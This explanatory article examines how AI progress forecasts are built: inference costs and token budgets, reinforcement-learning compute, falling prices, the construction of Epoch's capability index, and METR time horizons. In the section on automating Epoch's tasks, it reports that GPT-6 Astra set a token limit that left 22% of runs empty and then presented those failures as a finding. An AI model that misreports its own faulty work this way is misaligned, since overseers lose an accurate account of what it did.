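Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, though he illustrates this with invented data. AISI's token counts offer fairly weak support until it publishes the full analysis. Across software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed grew as human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so cost relative to a human would stay the same or fall. But AISI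 also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. Taken literally, that would be a much steeper relationship, with 1,000 times as many tokens for a task 60 times as long.

Ord also calculated the models' cost per hour of human work on METR's tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its hourly cost rose steeply as tasks approached its limit. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 handled longer tasks than o3 at about a third of the hourly cost, which fits Greenblatt's account of progress between models.

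METR's position depends on measuring time horizons with token limits high enough for a model's success rate to level off, so giving the same model more tokens should add little. If that holds for every model, larger token budgets alone can't explain the rise in time horizons. Newer models could still need more spending to reach the point where their success rates level off, and the time horizon doesn't measure that spending.

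METR acknowledges that a score at the plateau has no clear definition if performance never levels off. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models showed no plateau as their budgets grew. A forecaster who relies on the time horizon should therefore also track the cost of successful runs divided by the human cost of the same tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether costs double faster than horizons. If they do, part of the trend comes from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost.

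### The one-time growth of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem during training, because its compute could grow much faster than total training compute only while it was a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction s of training compute, its compute can outgrow the total by at most a factor of 1/s, which is 100x at a share of 1%, 5x at 20% and 2x at 50%.

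If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, the first hundredfold increase makes the two equal and roughly doubles the total. Another hundredfold increase, with pre-training unchanged, multiplies the total by about 50. At 4x a year, total compute would take nearly three years to grow that much.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning also gives poor returns, apart from enabling longer reasoning. Ord's estimate comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The same rounded scores imply about 4,000 times more if each tenfold increase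 in compute adds a fixed number of percentage points, and about 11,000 times more if it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution with this estimate because the charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, a newer method improved more than twice as much with each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the cost.

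The two drivers also interact. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, so longer answers increase the compute needed for training too. If each attempt uses 30 times as many tokens, the same number of attempts needs about 30 times as much compute.

There is little public evidence on the current share. For DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pre-training, or a sixth of the combined total. Anthropic's December 2026 figures for its Claude models don't separate reinforcement learning from pre-training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became a sizable share of spending, but it didn't measure that share. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, although METR had moved to a harder set of tasks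 by then. Without a measured share, a forecaster should try several values of s.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Using more inference compute would be less of an obstacle if the price of each result fell quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's September estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

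The price of reaching a given score falls 75x a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7x a year two years later. A version of o3 from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Gundlach and colleagues split an earlier price decline, from April 2024 to November 2025, into the effects of hardware, profit margins and algorithms. They took the hardware effect from existing estimates of chip prices. For margins, they assumed that competition keeps the price of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, close to cost. They then divided the price decline for all models by the decline for open-weight models to get the effect of shrinking margins. They attributed the rest to algorithms.

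| Part of the price decline | GPQA Diamond | Share in log terms | AIME | Share in log terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1.43x | 21% | 1.43x | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.2x | 70% | 3.3x | 48% |
| Margins | 1.15x | 9% | 2.5x | 37% |
| Total | 5.3x | 100% | 11.7x | 100% |

Dividing Epoch AI's 13x a year by the same hardware and margin factors would leave 7.9x for algorithms using the GPQA Diamond margins, or 3.7x using the AIME margins. This is only a rough split because the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks. The original factors are also uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, the total has a 90% confidence interval of 2.4x to 11.5x, so a margin factor of 1.15x could easily be noise.

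The hardware factor may also be slightly too high. The underlying estimate is that performance per dollar improves 30% a year, or 1.3x, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% fall in cost, which is 1.43x. Using 1.3x would raise the algorithmic part for GPQA Diamond from 3.22x to 3.5x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 1.3x for hardware but keeps the original 3.22x for algorithms, and these multiply to 4.2x, less than the measured 4.6x for open-weight models.

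"Algorithms" here includes anything other than hardware and margins that reduces the cost of an answer, such as distillation and better training data. A better training method might let a smaller model reach the same score, which would reduce both training and inference costs. Multiplying this 3x to 8x by the growth in algorithmic efficiency from training studies could therefore count the same improvement twice.

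Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or about 2.1x a year. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu's index covers posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year.

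In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that falling prices make the burden of inference temporary. In its example, reaching about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

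How long a new capability stays expensive depends on how fast its cost falls. If it first requires 100 times the usual spending, its cost returns to the old level after 1.8 years if costs fall 13x a year, 2.9 years at 5x and over six years at Zhu's 2.1x. By then, the frontier may depend on even larger budgets. Forecasts of widespread use should include this delay, and forecasts of record scores should include how much developers will pay to set them.

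### Measuring inference capacity

Even if prices fall, the supply of chips limits how much developers can increase inference. FLOP is a poor measure of this capacity. To generate each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and stored context from memory, and large models run across many chips that exchange data. If memory or the connections between chips are the bottleneck, a chip that performs more operations per second may not produce tokens any faster.

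Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for these limits by comparing chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Jason Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales to estimate the inference capacity available for AI agents. That capacity grew an estimated 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6x.

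Growth in raw compute accounts for 63% of that increase in log terms. The other 37% comes from a 1.8x gain in the agentic work chips can do per unit of raw compute. If both growth rates continued for two years, inference capacity would grow 21-fold and raw compute 6.8-fold, so a forecast based on raw compute alone would be too low by a factor of three. One year of data doesn't establish a trend, though, and the ratio could change with the next generation of chips.

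Developers can use the added capacity to complete more tasks or devote more capacity to each one. If the number of tasks triples while capacity grows 4.6x, capacity per task grows only about 1.5x, well below the yearly growth of 3x to 18x in the cost of record scores. The two rates use different units, but the gap suggests that record scores may increasingly reflect budgets that most users don't have.

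## What a benchmark index is made of

Better training and larger inference budgets both raise benchmark scores, but how much depends partly on the test's questions. In an index such as the ECI, scores can also depend on which tests are included (a composition effect).

### The S-curve of a single test

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved about 98% of a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to measure further progress.

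In log-odds, the record rose from −2.9 to +3.7 in 14 months, or about 0.47 a month. If that rise had been steady, the score would have gained 3 percentage points in the first month, 12 in the seventh and 1.4 in the last. Over the next year it could gain at most another 2.4 points, however much models improved. On a chart of percentages, progress would seem to speed up and then level off, even though the rate in log-odds never changed.

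The curve is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. As a simplification, suppose a model answers a question correctly as soon as its ECI passes the question's difficulty, and the best ECI rises 14 points a year. If the questions are spread evenly from 140 to 150, the best score goes from 0% to 100% in under nine months. If they are spread evenly from 120 to 170, that takes more than three and a half years. If half the questions are at 130 and half at 160, the best score jumps to 50%, stays there for over two years and then jumps to 100%.

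A plateau on one benchmark may therefore reflect a gap in difficulty between its questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, test designers can't fully avoid this problem, because spreading a thousand questions over a wider range of difficulty leaves fewer at each level and makes the measurement there noisier.

### Joining tests on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single test covers a long trend. The ECI joins them with a logistic curve, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

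p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the score a model should get on a benchmark, C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, also called its discrimination. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The formula comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. They usually apply it to individual questions, but the ECI applies it to each benchmark's overall score.

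Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. WeirdML tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

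Models that have taken both an old test and a new one provide the link between them. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the old one has a difficulty of 130. Model X scores 80% on the old test. Solving the formula for C gives:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α = 130 + 1.39 / 0.1 = 143.9

X scores only 20% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must be 157.7. Model Y takes only the new test and scores 60%, which gives it a capability of 161.8. We can now compare Y with models that took only the old test. The formula predicts that Y would score 96% on the old test.

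That comparison depends heavily on X. If a better setup had let X score 30% on the new test, the test's difficulty would be 152.3 and Y's capability 156.4. With the same answers, Y would be rated 5.4 points lower, which is nearly five months of progress at the recent rate.

In practice, many models link each pair of tests, so one bad score distorts the estimates less. But the data are still sparse. Ho and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, without using release dates or training compute.

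### What a point means

Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the frontier rises 14 points in a year, it advances by 70% of the gap between those two models.

Using a logistic curve also affects how scores are spaced. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different curve could stretch the upper part of the ECI scale while keeping the models in much the same order. The ECI trend is therefore straight partly because of the formula, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it far beyond the data.

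Relating the index's points to another measure gives them a more concrete meaning. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That relationship could change if the tasks behind either measure change.

### When the tests change

Adding a benchmark can change the index scores of models that nobody has retested. New tests are the biggest problem because few models do well on them. At a slope of 0.1, a score of 1% on a new test implies that the test's difficulty is 46 points above the model's capability, while a score of 2% implies a gap of 39 points. That seven-point difference can depend on one or two questions. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

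The set of tests has changed often. The index used about 37 benchmarks when GPT-5.5 Pro came out and 41 by June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions and Epoch AI's *Overview*. New results and refitting have also changed the scores of recent models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's score was 169 by November. Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 by late October, according to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

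These revisions matter when a forecaster builds a trend from scores as they were announced. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above Astra's score at the time but eight points above Astra's original score. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress and eight points is about seven. Downloading the whole series on a single date avoids the problem.

The weight of each test also changes without anyone adding or removing one. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less near 0% or 100%. Under that assumption, a test's weight in estimating a model's capability is roughly proportional to:

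α² × p × (1 − p) / σ²

where σ is the test's noise level. A test on which a model scores 97.6% has about a tenth of the weight it would have at 50%. And if two tests are equally noisy, one with ARC-AGI's slope has about seven times the weight of one with WeirdML's slope for a model near their shared difficulty. As models improve, influence over the index passes to harder tests, which may measure different skills.

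A change in an index's weights can look like faster progress. Suppose an index is a weighted average of coding ability, which rises 18 points a year, and all other ability, which rises 6. With coding weighted at 25%, the index rises 9 points a year. Once coding's weight has increased to 75%, the index rises 15 points a year, even though neither ability is improving any faster.

| Year | Coding | Other | Weight on coding | Index | Yearly gain | Index with weight fixed at 25% |
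| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 118 | 106 | 25% | 109 | 9 | 109 |
| 2 | 136 | 112 | 50% | 124 | 15 | 118 |
| 3 | 154 | 118 | 75% | 145 | 21 | 127 |
| 4 | 172 | 124 | 75% | 160 | 15 | 136 |

In year 3 the index gains 21 points, more than either ability gained. Improvement in the abilities, measured at the new weights, accounts for 15 of those points. The other 6 come from moving a quarter of the weight to coding, which was already 24 points ahead. A forecaster who extended the full 21-point gain would predict 166 for year 4, instead of the 160 predicted by extending only the 15 points of improvement.

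Using the same weights at the start and end of each year would remove the jump, but the yearly gains would still rise from 9 to 12 and then 15. The ECI probably behaves more like this corrected version, because refitting the difficulties absorbs much of any sudden change in level.

The lists of tests in the 2025 paper suggest that the real mix has shifted in this direction. At least seven of the 19 tests released since August 2024 are devoted to coding or mathematics, compared with none of the 11 released before 2021. Older tests now provide little information about the best models, so the newer ones largely determine the frontier's slope.

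### What developers train for and report

Developers also know which abilities the popular benchmarks measure. Coding and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of those two abilities, and had not sped up on WeirdML. The gains on the targeted tests may be real, but a forecaster can't assume that other abilities have improved as fast.

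Some models are more specialized than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

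Many scores come from outside Epoch AI, including some from the models' developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it had run only five of the benchmarks in the 2025 dataset. When a model had several results on the same benchmark under different settings, the researchers kept the highest, which favors models that people have tested more often.

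The tests also contain errors. If 8% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 92%, and the formula counts the missing 8% as a lack of ability. In its October 2026 reviews, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method starts with wide ranges of possible values for capabilities, difficulties and slopes, then narrows them to the combinations that are plausible given the benchmark scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

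The new method hardly changed scores on average, but it better handles the uncertainty in comparing models. Under the old method, GPT-5.5 Pro had an interval of 155 to 161, which included the scores of several competitors. Overlapping intervals don't show how likely one model is to be better than another, because the errors in their scores are related. If a test turns out to be harder than expected, the scores of all the models that did well on it rise together. The new method accounts for this. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

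Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on this scale because Epoch AI fixed their scores by definition. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two. These intervals are calculated with the logistic curve and the choice of tests held fixed, so they don't cover the composition effects in the toy example.

Very high scores remain a problem. The new method can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would by itself place a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would place it 22 points above. The full fit reduces this effect by allowing for noise and using the model's other scores.

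To limit such problems, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This rule becomes harder to meet as models improve. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most tests in Anthropic's internal version of the index were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain.

### A test on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also compared models on tasks that its employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes 11 such tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Graders used the same criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but all their outputs would have needed revision or been unusable.

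A model can score 65% by meeting only the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to automating the work. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

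The gap between 65% and 82% is large in ECI terms. It is 0.9 in log-odds, which equals about 4 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and 11 on one with WeirdML's. At the recent rate of progress, two models that have the same ECI score could be four to ten months apart on this work. But the tasks are few and come from one employer, so they can't show that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

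Another set of tasks gave the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering.

Benchmark results can disagree in these ways and still be strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median correlation with the ECI was 0.90, partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. Most benchmarks rank a new model above one from two years earlier, but they are much less reliable for ranking models released in the same month or for predicting how well a model will do a particular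 job.

Even on a test of real work, changing the mix of tasks can change a model's average score. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on 11 others, dropping the first task lowers its average from 68% to 65%. A trend based on successive versions of the test would then understate progress.

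### Checking an index trend

The most direct check on composition effects is to hold the set of benchmarks fixed and refit the index. This only works while the tests can still distinguish between models. If the index rises 14 points a year, scores on a test with ARC-AGI's slope go from 10% to 90% in about 18 months, and scores on one with WeirdML's slope take almost four years. Measuring a longer trend requires several overlapping periods, each with its own fixed set of tests.

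A forecaster can also drop one benchmark at a time. Suppose five equally weighted tests imply yearly gains of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 24 points, for an average of 14. Leaving out any of the first four gives an average between 14.25 and 15, but leaving out the last gives 11.5. Including that last test therefore adds 7.5 points to a three-year forecast. The forecaster should drop closely related tests together, such as the tiers of FrontierMath, because dropping only one could hide the influence they share.

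Splitting the index by domain helps show where a difference between two models comes from. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and scored 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 in software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further by estimating four separate skills for each model and how much each benchmark depends on each skill.

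Domain scores are less useful for comparing rates of progress. Epoch AI scales them to the same level as the general index, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 170. If every developer improved faster at mathematics than at other subjects, the scaling could hide much of the difference. Epoch AI's separate mathematics index has a similar problem. Like the ECI, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so both indices must show the same average progress between those two models. To find out which domain improved faster, a forecaster needs to use the benchmark scores themselves or compare progress with something outside the index, such as human performance.

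Finally, a forecaster can refit the index using only scores that Epoch AI or another independent group produced. If the slope falls, developers' choices about what to publish may have raised the original slope. This restriction shrinks the dataset, because many models will no longer have four informative scores. The slopes should therefore be compared using the same models in both datasets. Otherwise, the change in which models are included will also affect the comparison.

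## What the task time horizon is made of

METR's time horizon uses a logistic curve like the ECI's, but it measures difficulty independently of the models, by how long skilled people need for each task. The result is in minutes or hours, so nobody has to choose a scale for it. However, any error in the human times carries over to the horizon, and the method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

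### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The measurement has four steps:

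1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the average of their logarithms, converted back to minutes).
2. Run the model on each task several times and score every run as a success or a failure. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time.
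4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has this formula, where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The remaining parameter, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

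A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them among themselves. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

### A small example

Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each:

| Human time | Successes in ten runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
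| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8% |

The fitted curve has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. An 80% success rate means log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, so the task's length has to be halved 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times. That makes the 80% horizon 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in their data, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

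Now suppose a newer model succeeds four times on the 4-hour task and three times on the 16-hour task, with the other results unchanged. Its 50% horizon rises to about 2.1 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 10 minutes, even though the model did at least as well as the older one on every task. The better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that determines the 80% horizon. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) acknowledges that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it used this one because it wanted a method that was easy to understand and had treated the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

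A model may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in a statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and estimating a horizon precisely requires many different tasks.

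Long tasks have been scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The estimate was this low even though the model succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The post counts only 14 samples in the range that mattered most, so changing a few tasks could have moved the estimate noticeably.

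### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A fit to only the models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days.

METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because a model that solves nearly every task has few failures from which to estimate where its success curve falls. In November, Kinniment and colleagues switched to longer and harder tasks, which produced the current estimates of time horizons up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

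The change of tasks probably explains only a small part of the faster rate. The old chart already showed a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rate rose from 1.8 doublings per year in the original study to 3.0 on the old chart and 3.3 in November, so about four-fifths of the increase came before METR changed the tasks.

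If β is still 0.6, a year with 3.3 doublings adds 2.0 to the log-odds of success on any given task. Next year's best model would then have an 88% chance of completing a task that this year's best model completes half the time. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the chance would be 74%.

The November report also covers tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar."

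Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the report includes only a few judgment tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Extending the 3.6-month doubling therefore forecasts progress only on work with checkable answers. The evidence doesn't yet support any particular doubling time for other work.

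### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the expanded suite of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models could solve it, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

The spline is nearly straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a log plot.

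A toy example shows how this affects the slope. Suppose a model's ability rises by 2 units a year. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes it adds only 0.25.

| Rise in the horizon | Difficulty to overcome | Time needed | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.83 units | 5 months | 1.5 months |
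| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 units | 20 months | 6 months |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the horizon doubles four times as often while it crosses the flat stretch. Someone who extended the 1.5-month doubling time past 30 minutes would forecast that the horizon reaches 5 hours in five months, but it would take 20 months.

METR's published chart doesn't show such a burst, because its method fits a straight line through the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of the models' abilities to fit METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.996. Their spline-based horizons matched METR's less closely. The slope of METR's chart is therefore a reasonable guide to how steadily ability has grown, but its horizons for the GPT-4 generation aren't accurate as lengths of human work.

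The reanalysis has little effect on the recent trend. Its improvements are largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' estimates move outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same result. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain the current 3.6-month doubling.

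The evidence for the spline is fairly good. It predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures tried, although the differences for individual models were mostly too small to be sure of. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to METR data and got an R² of 0.81. That doesn't rule out the flat stretch, because a straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in the middle. The original tasks run from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers fewer than four of them.

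*BRIDGE* then uses its line in reverse, to estimate human times for tasks nobody has timed. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, 92% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time. This method is much cheaper than paying people, but it assumes the relationship between difficulty and time is already known, so it couldn't reveal another flat stretch among longer tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than those in the current data. If difficulty rose slowly between, say, 30 and 200 hours, time horizons would rise quickly even if models kept improving at the same rate. If it rose steeply, the trend would seem to stall.

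### What changes the level and what changes the slope

The toy example follows a general rule:

doublings per year = yearly gain in ability / difficulty added by each doubling of human time

A distortion changes the slope only if it affects later models more than earlier ones, or longer tasks more than shorter ones.

| Part | Changes only the level if | Changes the slope if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model ability | it jumps once and then grows as before | it starts to grow faster or slower |
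| Mix of tasks | the new tasks are harder by the same amount at every length | the extra difficulty grows or shrinks with length |
| Human times | they are wrong by the same factor at every length | the error grows or shrinks with length |
| Success threshold | β is the same for every model | β rises or falls from one model to the next |
| Run budget | more tokens multiply every horizon equally | newer models gain more from extra tokens |

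Human times are the part most likely to be badly wrong. On the original tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR's standard calculation leaves out the failures. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The larger shift described earlier, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%, because these errors affect old and new models similarly.

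ErnestScribbler couldn't test for the bias that arises if stronger people timed the harder tasks, and this bias might be more serious. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, but a typical professional would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. The true rise is then five doublings, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.2. Over a longer rise, from 1 minute to 16 hours, the same error would shorten the doubling time by only 9%. This kind of error therefore affects a trend fitted to a few recent models much more than one that goes back to 2019.

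Estimated human times create the same risk, and they have become more common. Researchers estimated the times for 21 of the original 170 tasks, or 12%. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% in the expanded suite, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November 2026 suite are estimates. Cotra notes that estimates are more common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. If people overestimate the times for long tasks by more than those for short ones, the measured doubling time will be too short.

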